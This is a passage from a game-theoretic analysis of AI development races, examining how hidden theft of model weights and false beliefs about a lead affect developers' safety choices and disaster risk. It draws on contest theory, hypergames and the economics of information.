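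One partial exception is a laggard with almost no chance of winning. In the basic model, even this laggard cuts corners, because its safety level matters only if it wins. If the loser's precautions also affect safety, it has a reason to be careful, because it could ruin a rival's victory that it partly values. This reason applies only when enmity is below 1.

### Uncertainty about the technology and about the gap

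Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same logistic rule to ask when two states would agree to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses, which is fully safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. Their "winner's advantage" corresponds to enmity. The main change to the payoffs is that a disaster causes a loss of C, where a safe win is worth 1. A disaster can therefore be far worse than losing to a rival, whereas the earlier models treat the two as equally bad when enmity is 1.

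They call their measure of luck, σ (sigma), technological uncertainty. It equals 1/m. In the formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which one, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all.

More of this uncertainty favours a pause. If two states are level and the winner's advantage is at its maximum, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2. With less to gain from racing, a state will pause at a lower C, the harm from a disaster. The model's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if C is at least 1.6 when σ is 0.1, or 0.8 when σ is 0.2. A state will pause even when its rival races only if C is at least 8.9 or 2.2, respectively. Between these thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does,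 so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

When one state is ahead, there can also be an equilibrium in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is confident enough of winning to prioritize safety, and the laggard sees the leader's caution as an opportunity. Roussel and colleagues call this equilibrium "Subversion".

In all these cases, both states know the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, along with the possibility that states disagree about how bad a disaster would be. They conjecture that states less sure of the gap would be more willing to pause, in line with the 2013 results.

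Emery-Xu and colleagues leave similar questions open. They assume that everyone agrees on how decisive the race is, but point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is highly decisive. They also propose studying states that spy on each other. Their model treats effective espionage as one way capabilities might become public, but when a theft goes unnoticed, only the thief learns from it.

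The conjecture about uncertainty also does not extend to a competitor that is wrong about its lead. A competitor that has not noticed a theft is sure of the gap, so it chooses its safety level based on the chance of winning it would have if the gap were what it believes.

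## What happens when the leader's lead is false

The race models described so far do not cover a leader that is wrong about its lead. The results below come from an original calculation that applies Armstrong and colleagues' published payoffs to that case.

The model starts with a race between two developers in which the higher score always wins and only the winner's safety counts. One developer, the victim, is ahead by Δ but believes it is ahead by D. It also believes that D is common knowledge, so it expects its rival to behave like a developer that is D behind. The rival, called the thief, knows both the true gap and what the victim believes. Each developer chooses its safety level once, without seeing the other's choice.

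### How the thief undercuts the victim

The victim behaves like any leader with public information, choosing a safety level of s = D/e, or full safety if D is at least e. It gives up its lead to be more cautious, but because the lead is false, it gives up time that it does not have. Real developers also trade their lead for caution to some extent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

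The thief starts Δ behind, so it finishes first if its safety level is below s − Δ. It has no reason to go much lower, because extra recklessness would only endanger its own victory. Its best way to win is therefore to choose a level a hair below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it let the victim win, it would get (1 − e)s. Winning is better if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to Δ < es.

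If D is no more than e, then es equals D, and the thief wins whenever D exceeds Δ. If D is larger than e, the victim is fully careful, and the thief wins whenever Δ is below e. In general, the thief wins only if the victim overestimates its lead and the true gap is smaller than e.

When the thief wins, its safety level is D/e − Δ if the believed gap is at most e, and 1 − Δ if the gap is larger. The disaster risk is 1 minus that level. The victim's belief therefore affects how careful both competitors are. As the believed gap grows, up to e, the victim takes more care, and the thief can take more care too and still win.

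### A worked example

Suppose enmity is 1. One competitor has a capability of 0.9 and its rival has 0.3, until the rival steals the leader's model and rises to 0.9. The victim still thinks it is 0.6 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The thief chooses slightly less safety and wins. The table compares this case with others in which the competitors have different knowledge.

| Situation | Victim's safety | Rival's safety | Disaster risk | Who wins |
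|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, rival at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 40% | Victim |
| Hidden theft, rival believed to be at 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 40% | Thief |
| Hidden theft, rival believed to be at 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% | Thief |
| Hidden theft, victim knows only its own capability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 55% | Thief |
| Theft known to all | 0 | 0 | 100% | Even chance |

In the fourth row, the victim follows the private-information rule, x/(1 + e), which gives 0.45 for a capability of 0.9. It has no specific belief about this rival, but it still assumes that the rival's capability is unrelated to its own. The thief can predict and undercut its choice as easily as before, so the victim still loses, and it would need to suspect a theft to have a chance.

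Whether the false belief is safer than ignorance depends on how large the old lead was. Compared with a victim that knows only its own capability, one that thinks its rival's capability is 0.3 takes more care, and one that thinks it is 0.6 takes less.

The danger in the last row comes from common knowledge of the theft. If the victim discovered the theft secretly, it could win by choosing a safety level very slightly below the thief's 0.6, and the disaster risk would be about 40 percent.

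A victim that never finds out expects a payoff of 0.6 but gets 0, because at an enmity of 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Players had similar surprises in the simulated AI races described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They often stole model weights or algorithmic secrets, and the victims frequently discovered only late in the game that their efforts might have been wasted.

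### A theft that closes only part of the gap

A thief may still not catch up with the leader. It may lack the computing power or know-how to use a stolen model fully, or it may have stolen something less valuable than the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing model weights could still erase much of a developer's lead.

Suppose the theft raises the rival only to 0.7, so the victim is still ahead by 0.2. If everyone knows this, the victim chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, with a disaster risk of 80 percent. If the theft is hidden, the thief wins, but it has to make up the remaining 0.2 by setting its safety level 0.2 below the victim's. If the victim thinks the rival is at 0.3, the thief's safety level is 0.4 and the disaster risk is 60 percent, lower than when everyone knows the truth. If the victim thinks the rival is at 0.6, and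 so imagines a smaller lead, the thief's level is 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent, higher than when everyone knows the truth.

The dividing line follows from comparing the two winners. The thief's safety level under the false belief is D/e − Δ, and the victim's under the truth is Δ/e. The first is higher only if

D > Δ(1 + e).

The false belief is therefore safer only if the theft has closed more than e/(1 + e) of the gap that the victim believes in, where e is the enmity. That fraction is a third at an enmity of 0.5 and half at an enmity of 1, so at an enmity of 1 the victim must believe that its lead is more than twice as large as it is. This condition holds for believed gaps of up to e. Beyond that, the victim is already fully careful, and the false belief is safer only if the true gap is below e/(1 + e).

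A hidden partial theft always raises the risk by exactly Δ compared with a race without theft. A thief that is still behind is thus worse for the world than one that has caught up completely. If the thief used the copy to move ahead of the victim, it could be even more careful. At a capability of 1.1, it could choose a safety level of almost 0.8 and still beat a victim that chooses 0.6.

At lower enmity, the false belief can also raise the victim's own payoff. With an enmity of 0.5, a victim that thinks it is 0.6 ahead is fully careful. If the thief is actually level, it wins with full safety, and the victim gets 0.5. Had both sides known they were level, disaster would have been certain and the victim would have got nothing. If the victim is really ahead by 0.2, its payoff is 0.4 whether or not it knows the true gap. If it is ahead by 0.4, it does much better knowing the truth, because it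 would get 0.8 by winning but gets only 0.3 when the thief wins. The false belief never helps the victim finish first.

### A leader that thinks the race is close

The opposite mistake is to underestimate a lead. A developer could do this if it wrongly concluded that a rival had stolen its model and so thought the two were level. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that any developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and so raise the risk.

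In the model, such a leader still chooses D/e, but D is now smaller than Δ. The rival could win only with a safety level below D/e − Δ, which is either impossible or worth less to it than losing. The leader therefore wins, but the risk of disaster is (Δ − D)/e higher than necessary. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader is at 0.9 and its rival is at 0.3, but the leader thinks the rival is at 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 when 0.6 would have been enough, so the risk is 90 percent instead of 40 percent, and the leader's payoff is 0.1 instead of 0.6.

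The next table shows both mistakes on the same scale. Throughout, the true gap is 0.2, enmity is 1, and the rival knows what the leader believes.

| Gap the leader believes in | Who wins | Winner's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | Leader | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.2 (correct) | Leader | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.21 | Rival | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.3 | Rival | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.4 | Rival | 0.20 | 80% |
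| 0.6 | Rival | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 or more | Rival | 0.80 | 20% |

The race always becomes more dangerous when the leader underestimates its lead. Overestimating the lead can make the race more or less dangerous. A slight overestimate is about as dangerous as believing there is no lead at all, because the leader takes its rival just lightly enough that the rival can win, but only by giving up nearly all its safety. If the leader is wildly overconfident, the rival wins without having to rush.

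A leader that overestimates its lead loses the race, while one that underestimates it still wins but takes more risk than necessary. At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, so the leader would rather underestimate its lead. Everybody else, if they do not mind who wins, would often prefer the leader to greatly overestimate its lead.

### When the thief draws exactly level

If a theft brings the thief exactly level with the victim (Δ = 0) and stays hidden, it changes who wins but not the risk of disaster. The thief's safety level is the same as the victim's, which is the same as it would have been without the theft. This is true of every individual race, so it is also true on average.

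Comparing wrong information with no information then requires no new formulas. Suppose the weaker of two developers always steals from the stronger. If the victim's once-correct information about its rival is out of date, the average risk equals the 2013 model's risk under public information. If the victim knows only its own capability, the thief matches the safety level that the stronger developer would have chosen anyway, and the average risk equals the model's risk under private information. If the victim doesn't know even its own capability, the average risk equals the risk under no information.

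| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | False lead | Victim knows only its own capability | Victim knows no capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 49% | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 56% | 0% |

If everyone knew about the theft, the risk would be 100 percent in every row, because this version of the model does not include luck.

A false lead is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability when the capability range (µ) is wide, and safer when enmity and the range are both low. The tipping point between them is the same as the one between public and private information, and it falls to a µ of 1 when enmity is 1. A competitor with a false lead bases its decisions on the lead it used to have, while one that knows only its own capability bases them on that capability.

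On average, a false lead is more dangerous than complete ignorance, but the victim of a theft is unlikely to be completely ignorant.

The victim loses in all three cases, so its payoff is (1 − e) times the probability that the thief causes no disaster. The kind of knowledge that is safest for the world is therefore also best for the victim. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the victim's payoff averages 0.29 with a false lead and 0.22 if it knows only its own capability. Without the theft, it would have averaged 0.58.

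### Adding luck

In the model used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the results are less extreme. In an example with a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 1, the victim again thinks it is 0.6 ahead when the two are level. Based on that belief, it chooses a safety level of 0.70, expects its rival to choose 0.28, and estimates its own chance of winning at 71 percent.

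The thief applies the same best-response formula to the true gap and the victim's actual choice, which gives it a safety level of 0.57. The victim's real chance of winning is 35 percent.

| Situation | Victim's safety | Rival's safety | Victim's chance of winning | Disaster risk | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, true gap of 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 71% | 42% | 0.50 |
| Hidden theft | 0.70 | 0.57 | 35% | 38% | 0.24 |
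| Theft known to all | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Neither knows any capability (µ = 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 31% | 0.34 |

The hidden theft now slightly reduces the disaster risk. Without the theft, the rival is weak and reckless and wins more than a quarter of the time. After it, the rival wins more often but is twice as careful. These effects also roughly cancel out when the victim believes its lead is smaller or larger. If it thinks it is 0.3 ahead, the risk is 51 percent with the hidden theft and 55 percent without it. If it thinks it is 1 ahead, the risk is 18 percent with the theft and 17 percent without it. The result that a hidden theft leaves the risk unchanged therefore approximately holds even in a race with some luck.

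Common knowledge of the theft is still the most dangerous case, although luck lowers the risk from 100 to 60 percent. The victim is more likely to win under common knowledge than with a false lead, but its payoff is slightly lower because so many of its victories end in disaster.

The 31 percent risk in the last row applies only if both developers are ignorant. If only the victim were ignorant and the thief knew that they were level, the thief would again choose a safety level of about 0.57, and the risk would be 39 percent. The risk is about the same if the victim knows only its own capability. With a µ of 1, a numerical solution of the best responses gives such a victim, at a capability of 0.9, a safety level of roughly 0.70, which the mistaken victim also chooses. In this example, the risk therefore depends much more on the thief knowing something the victim does not than on whether the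 victim has a false belief about its rival or no belief at all.

Underestimating a lead still lowers the victim's payoff. If the victim is 0.6 ahead but thinks the two are level, it chooses 0.40. It wins 89 percent of the time, but the disaster risk rises from 42 to 62 percent and its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.36.

When luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner, the leader can learn that a rival has caught up without this raising the risk of disaster. At a decisiveness of 2 and an enmity of 1, level developers are fully careful. If a laggard 0.5 behind caught up through theft, the disaster risk would therefore fall from 8 percent to zero, whether or not the leader knew about the theft.

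*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a different kind of model and also finds that catching up can be good for safety. Two states gain knowledge over time by chance, and in each period they decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. When the states are bitter rivals, a fairly capable laggard gambles for an advantage by deploying early, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is far behind, it deploys the technology only if it catches up, which raises the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner close enough behind to win by cheating. Both states know each other's progress, so the model supports the point about catching up but has no bearing on deception.

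### A thief that cannot or will not be careful

All these results assume that the thief has as much control over safety as the victim. The thief chooses the highest safety level that lets it win, and can always reach that level. A real thief may fall short of it, because stealing the weights gets the thief any training the victim has already given the model, but not the victim's monitoring systems, its tests or the staff who understand the model's faults.

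Suppose the thief cannot reach a safety level above 0.2. In the worked example without luck, it still beats the victim, which chooses 0.6, but the disaster risk is 80 percent. An equally capable thief with good safety methods would have brought the risk to 40 percent. The hidden theft now raises the risk because the winner is less careful than the victim would have been.

This can also make the false belief riskier than the truth. When the thief is 0.2 behind and the victim thinks the gap is 0.6, the risk is 60 percent under the false belief and 80 percent under the truth. But if the thief's safety level cannot exceed 0.1, the risk under the false belief is 90 percent. The truth would have been safer, because the victim would have known how much safety it had to give up and would have won.

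*AI 2027*, a scenario that extrapolates from current AI research, describes a careless thief. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the leak of a model's weights to a foreign power in that scenario sets off a sprint to copy and scale up the system without new safeguards, which erases any margin of safety. The scenario shows that the assumption of a careful thief is open to doubt, though it is not evidence of what a thief would do.

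If luck plays no part in the race, a thief knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. It gives up no more than that if it minds disasters even a little, though less than the victim does. How much it minds them affects whether it competes at all. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the victim is fully careful, and the thief is 0.8 behind. The thief could win with a safety level of 0.2. If it values a disaster at zero, it would rather lose, since defeat is worth 0.5 to it. If it values a disaster at half a victory, it gets 0.6 from winning, so it competes despite an 80 percent chance of disaster.

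If luck matters and the thief is always reckless, the disaster risk depends little on whether the victim knows about the theft. At a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 1, when a thief that is even with the victim always chooses a safety level of 0.1, the risk is 87 percent if the theft is hidden and 85 percent if the victim knows.

### A thief that misjudges what the victim knows

The thief needs to know both the true gap and that the victim is mistaken about it. Hypergame theory, a branch of game theory, models situations in which each player acts on its own version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a first-level hypergame as one in which no player realises that the versions differ, and a second-level hypergame as one in which at least one player does. The thief has so far been in a second-level hypergame.

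If the thief wrongly thinks the victim has noticed the theft, it behaves like an ordinary laggard. The same mistake was enough to make it reckless in the small race. For a race with almost no luck and a gap Δ of up to e, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e. If the two are level, the thief's safety level is therefore zero, while the victim's stays at 0.6, so the thief wins by a wide margin and disaster is certain.

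In the worked example, this mistake raises the risk from 40 to 100 percent. The thief still wins whenever D exceeds Δ, so the victim gains nothing from it. When luck also affects who wins, the effect is smaller but still large. At a decisiveness of 5, a thief that expects an informed victim chooses 0.40, and the disaster risk is 55 percent instead of 38 percent. That is only slightly below the 60 percent risk if both sides knew about the theft.

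A false lead is relatively safe only if the thief is confident that the victim has not detected the theft. A victim that bluffed by hinting that it knew about a possible theft could make the race more dangerous without improving its own position.

The thief might know that the victim is mistaken but not how large a lead the victim imagines. If the thief overestimates that imagined lead, it is too careful and loses. Suppose it knows only that the victim's safety level is between 0.3 and 0.6, with every value equally likely. If enmity is 1 and neither side is actually ahead, choosing a safety level above 0.3 would hurt the thief's chance of winning more than the safer victories would be worth to it. It therefore chooses 0.3 and is sure to win, with a disaster risk of 70 percent. Without the theft, the victim would have won with an average risk of 55 percent. A thief that had also read the victim's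 plans and schedules could avoid this extra risk, because it would know what the victim was going to do.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The loser's precautions can count too, through the weighted average of safety levels that Emery-Xu and colleagues use.

At an enmity of 1 and with no luck, this change does not affect what either developer chooses when the gap is public. Defeat is still worth nothing to the laggard and any victory is worth something, so the leader must still limit its safety level to the size of the gap. But the laggard's lack of safety now adds to the risk of disaster. If the two levels count equally, a race without a theft has a leader at 0.6 and a laggard at zero, so the average safety is 0.3 and the disaster risk is 70 percent. After a hidden theft, both developers are at about 0.6, so the risk is about 40 percent.

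The literal reading, that the theft makes the world safer, is misleading because the theft also gives the loser's precautions more weight. If only the winner's precautions count before the theft and both sides' count equally afterwards, the risk is 40 percent both before and after.

Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine two dangerous systems. If each could cause a disaster on its own, the race would end safely only if both were safe. If both are at 0.6 and their failures are independent, the chance that both are safe is 0.36, so the disaster risk after a hidden theft would be 64 percent. On this assumption, the theft raises the risk considerably even though the thief is as careful as the victim, because it adds a second powerful system whatever the victim believes.

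### More than two developers

In a race with more developers, a thief that secretly catches up with the leader still only has to undercut it slightly, which also beats everyone behind the leader. If the other developers don't know about the theft, the risk is again the same as it would be without the theft, even if the thief was in last place.

The average risk of a false lead equals the public-information risk for the same number of developers, which Bova and colleagues restate as a single formula. When the capability range is wide, adding competitors therefore increases the difference in risk between holding a false belief and knowing only one's own capability. With many competitors, the leader usually has a rival close behind, so even a leader that is wrong about one rival tends to think its lead is small.

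The result changes if two rivals have each stolen the leader's model and drawn level with it. If each knows about the other, the leader's caution no longer protects anyone, because the thieves also have to beat each other. Since both know that they are level, they give up all their safety. If each instead believes that it is the only thief, both stay just below the leader's safety level, and the disaster risk is the same as before either theft.

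## What the wider theory says about mistaken players and the value of information

Economists have long studied contests between people who overrate themselves and, separately, whether knowing more can leave a player worse off. Both literatures are relevant to a competitor that wrongly believes it is ahead, although neither was developed with stolen AI models in mind.

### Overconfidence in contests

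In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each player chooses how much effort to put in, and its chance of winning the prize equals its share of the total effort. A player that puts in 30 hours against a rival's 10 wins three times out of four. The loser does not recover its effort. Economists use this model to study lawsuits, elections, wars and research races.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study players who think their effort counts for more than it does. If a player's own effort is a and its rivals' efforts add up to b, an overconfident player estimates its chance of winning as

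λa/(λa + b),

where λ (lambda) is greater than 1. Dividing top and bottom by λ turns this into a/(a + b/λ), so overrating oneself has exactly the same effect as underrating one's rivals.

Suppose that the prize is worth 1, a unit of effort costs 1, and all n players are equally able and equally overconfident. Each then chooses an effort of

λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)²,

which is highest when λ = n − 1. With two players, that threshold is 1, so any overconfidence reduces effort. It falls from 0.25 for unbiased players to 0.16 when λ is 4. With five players, effort rises from 0.16 for unbiased players to 0.22 when λ is 2, peaks at 0.25 when λ is 4, and then declines.

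Extra effort raises a player's chance of winning most when that chance is about even. In a contest between two equals, an overconfident player thinks its chance is already better than even, so it makes less effort. With five equals, each has a 20 percent chance, and mild overconfidence moves its estimate closer to a half, where more effort seems worthwhile. A λ of about 1.53, at which each of the five thinks its chance is a little over 27 percent, is enough to make them together spend the whole value of the prize. Overconfidence also draws more players into the contest, even when it makes everyone in it work harder.

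Usually only one side wrongly believes it is ahead. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) shows that when two players have equal ability, a bias on either side makes both try less hard than two unbiased players would. The overconfident player eases off because it thinks it is winning, and its rival can then ease off a little too. An extremely confident player hardly tries at all, and its payoff approaches zero.

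### What effort stands for in a race

The counterpart of effort in a race model is the safety a developer gives up, 1 − s. For the chance of winning, the match with the race that includes luck is exact. A victim that believes in a gap of D when the true gap is Δ misjudges its chances just as an overconfident contestant does, with

λ = exp(m × (D − Δ)),

where m is decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 5, a false lead of 0.6 corresponds to a λ of about 20. The two-player theorem does not strictly cover this race, because it assumes diminishing returns to effort, but the false-lead calculation agrees with it: both victim and thief gave up less safety than two developers who knew they were level.

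The cost of effort doesn't match so well. A contestant pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. When enmity is 1 and only the winner's safety counts, a developer pays for cutting corners only if it wins. Its best response, s = 1/(m(1 − P)), therefore rises with its estimated chance of winning, P, however many rivals it has. For n equally capable and equally overconfident developers, it gives

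s = (λ + n − 1)/(m(n − 1)).

With five developers and a decisiveness of 5, raising λ from 1 to 2 raises each developer's safety from 0.25 to 0.30, whereas in the Tullock contest it would make each player try harder. The finding that mild overconfidence intensifies a crowded contest therefore does not apply to this kind of race. It might apply if cutting corners also harmed losers, for example if an accident in a developer's own laboratory hurt that developer no matter who finished first.

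### Which mistake the victim makes

Players can also be overconfident about the cost of effort. *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) finds that moderate overconfidence can help a player outperform an unbiased opponent. The overconfident player underestimates its cost of effort, so it tries harder, which discourages its rival. In a two-player Tullock contest with a prize of 1, a player that believes its cost of effort is half the true value chooses an effort of 0.44, against its rival's 0.22, and wins two times out of three.

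A developer would make this mistake if it underestimated the danger of skipping tests. The mistake would be worse in the race than in the contest, because the rival would not be discouraged. At an enmity of 1, a rival that expects to lose more often has less to protect, so it cuts safety further. But a theft gives the victim no reason to misjudge the danger of skipping tests. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also doubt that the cost mistake is common. They argue that overconfident leaders usually know the stakes and the effort required but overrate their chances.

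Even a mistake about ability can make a player try harder in some contests. In the tournament model of Lazear and Rosen, which adds luck to each player's output, mild overconfidence can raise both effort and the chance of winning, because the player overestimates how much each hour of its work produces. A victim of theft, by contrast, knows how much time a skipped test saves and is wrong only about where its rival stands.

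The closest match is the model in *Confidence Management in Tournaments* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2020). An established employee competes for promotion with a new colleague. Everyone knows the established employee's ability, but only the new colleague knows whether their own is high or low. The established employee believes that the new colleague's ability is high with probability q, which may differ from the true probability. In the case of a theft, the victim is the established employee, the rival is the new colleague, and high ability means that the rival holds a copy. If the victim has ruled out theft, q is zero.

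Write A for the victim's ability, and H and L for the rival's ability with and without the copy. The model measures ability by how much winning is worth to a player. The victim's effort, x, is then given by

√x = ((1 − q)/√L + q/√H) / (1/A + (1 − q)/L + q/H).

A rival of ability H responds with an effort of √(Hx) − x. Whether the victim's effort rises or falls with q depends on whether the victim is the favourite, which here means A is greater than √(LH). A favourite that underrates its rival makes less effort, whereas an underdog that underrates its rival makes more, because it is less discouraged. If the copy brings the thief level, H equals A and L is lower, so the victim is always the favourite.

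Deng and colleagues analyse the problem from the viewpoint of an employer that wants its staff to work hard. The journal version, *Confidence management in contests*, warns that correcting an employee's bias may be counterproductive because it can reduce effort. For an overconfident favourite, however, the formula implies that correction increases effort. An employer would welcome this, but in a race the extra effort reduces safety.

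### Agreeing to disagree

To predict what a mistaken player will do, a theorist must also decide what that player thinks its rival believes. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris use a common approach in which the players agree to disagree. Each knows that the other holds a different view and is sure that its own is right. Each therefore predicts the other's effort correctly, and they disagree only about what those efforts will achieve.

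This describes many overconfident people quite well. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a survey in which experienced financial managers thought that other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not recognise it in themselves. It does not describe the victim of a secret theft, because a victim who knew that its rival considered them level would have to wonder why, and theft is one obvious explanation.

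A hypergame fits better. According to Trencsenyi and colleagues, the players' versions of the game may differ in who is playing, what each player can do and what each player wants. Analysts used the idea in 1979 to study the fall of France. The survey's example is a player that does not know about one of its opponent's options. The victim is in a similar position if it has never considered that its opponent could steal the model.

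The victim assumes that the thief sees the same game it does. In the false-lead calculation, the victim therefore makes the choice it would make in that game, and the thief makes its best response in the real one.

The table applies both approaches to a Tullock contest with a prize of 1 between two players who are actually equal. Where the victim is confidently wrong, it thinks its effort counts four times as much as its rival's. The second row uses the model of Deng and colleagues, with H = A = 1, L = 1/4 and q = 1/2.

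| What the victim believes | Victim's effort | Thief's effort | Victim's estimate of its chance | Its real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are equal, and both know it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| There is an even chance that the rival has a copy | 0.18 | 0.24 | 64% | 43% |
| It is far ahead, and the rival wrongly disagrees | 0.19 | 0.25 | 75% | 43% |
| It is far ahead, and the rival agrees | 0.16 | 0.24 | 80% | 40% |

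The victim does worst when it thinks that its rival agrees, because it expects a discouraged opponent and relaxes further. The difference is small in this example, so assuming that the players agree to disagree approximates the result of a single contest reasonably well. It does not approximate what the victim could learn by watching its rival. In the third row, the victim expects an effort of 0.25 from the thief and sees 0.25, so nothing contradicts its belief. In the last row, it expects 0.16 and the thief puts in 50% more.

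Hypergame theorists call such an unexpected outcome a strategic surprise. Their equivalent of the Nash equilibrium, as Trencsenyi and colleagues define it, is a set of choices that is an equilibrium in every player's version of the game. No such set exists here, because the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 0.16 in the victim's game and 0.25 in the real game. A false lead can decide a contest in which each side moves once, but it is unstable if the victim can observe its rival and is willing to draw conclusions from what it sees.

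### Information for a lone decision-maker

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who has no rivals. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, traces the idea to earlier work by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Savage reasoned that a person who receives evidence can ignore it, so they can still achieve any result they could have achieved without it.

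The guarantee does not cover false information that the decision-maker trusts. Suppose a firm must decide whether to rebuild its servers, and there is a 50% chance of an intruder. Rebuilding is worth 6 either way. Leaving them alone is worth 10 if there is no intruder and 0 if there is one.

- A firm that knows only the odds rebuilds, and gets **6**.
- A firm that always hears "no intruder", and believes it, carries on, and gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = **5** on average.

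A firm that always learned the truth would carry on when that was safe and rebuild when it was not, for an average of 8. False reassurance harms the firm when there is an intruder, because the firm then gets 0 instead of the 6 it would have got by acting on the odds. For a lone decision-maker, believing something false can't lead to a better result than knowing the truth, though it can lead to a better result than ignorance if it happens to favour the right choice.

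Good's theorem also measures the value of evidence by the decision-maker's own probabilities. In the example, a correct report would be worth 3 to the falsely reassured firm, because it would raise the average from 5 to 8. But a firm that is certain there is no intruder expects to learn nothing from a report, so it values the report at zero and won't pay even a small amount for an investigation. Similarly, a firm that is wrongly certain it leads a race has no incentive to check whether it does.

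In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out another limit of Good's argument, which assumes people are certain they will revise their beliefs by the standard rule. Someone with good reason to doubt this may rationally refuse free evidence. A developer that feared its staff would panic at an ambiguous security alert would be in this position.

### Why knowing more can hurt in a game

When other people react to what a player knows, the player cannot avoid the effects of the information by ignoring it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can lower welfare for this reason. The usual example is insurance. Two farmers who do not know whose field will flood can agree to share their harvests, but once a public forecast shows which field will flood, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to agree.

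Wheeler describes a small game by the economist Martin Osborne in which information harms the player who receives it. Player 2 can make a modest choice or gamble on one of two others. Only one gamble can succeed, and neither player knows at first which one it is. Player 1 can trust player 2 or protect itself. If player 1 trusts player 2 and player 2 makes the modest choice, each gets 2. If player 2 instead gambles correctly, it gets 3 and player 1 gets nothing.

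If player 2 does not know the fact, gambling against a trusting opponent is worth only 1.5 to it, so it makes the modest choice and player 1 can safely trust it. If player 2 openly learns the fact, player 1 expects it to gamble correctly and protects itself, which leaves both worse off. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* adds a version in which player 2 learns the fact but player 1 falsely believes that player 2 has not.

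| What the players know | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the fact | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 knows it, and player 1 is aware of this | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 knows it, and player 1 thinks it does not | 0 | 3 |

The last row resembles a hidden theft, with the victim as player 1. The victim's false belief gives it a lower payoff in Osborne's game than either shared ignorance or the truth, since player 1 can use the truth to protect itself without endangering anyone. In the race with luck, the victim does better with the false belief than with the truth, because its only response to the truth is to cut safety.

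Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that information never hurts its holder in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A race at an enmity of 1 would be such a game, apart from a constant, if it carried no risk of disaster. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify games in which more information benefits everybody, roughly those with a single outcome that is best for all players. A race at an enmity of 0 fits that description, since both developers care only that somebody wins safely. Openness can therefore do harm in the 2013 race model only when there is both rivalry and a shared danger.

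### What a player learns in secret

Information hurts player 2 in Osborne's game because player 1 knows that player 2 has it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, since player 1's knowledge also changes when player 2 goes from ignorant to openly informed. To isolate the effect of player 2's knowledge, Neyman places both cases inside one larger game with incomplete information. He proves that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when only its own information improves.

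Savage's argument also applies in games if rivals cannot tell whether a player has received the information, because their behaviour then cannot depend on it. The player can treat that behaviour as fixed, as a lone decision-maker treats the weather, and can always act as it would have done without the information. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, call this covert information. Information is overt when rivals can see a player acquire it.

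A thief whose theft stays hidden gains both the copy and the knowledge that the victim is mistaken. Neyman's theorem concerns only the knowledge. In the small race with three levels of safety, that knowledge let the thief be quick rather than reckless, which raised its expected payoff by 0.30, from 0.65 to 0.95, on top of whatever it gained from the copy.

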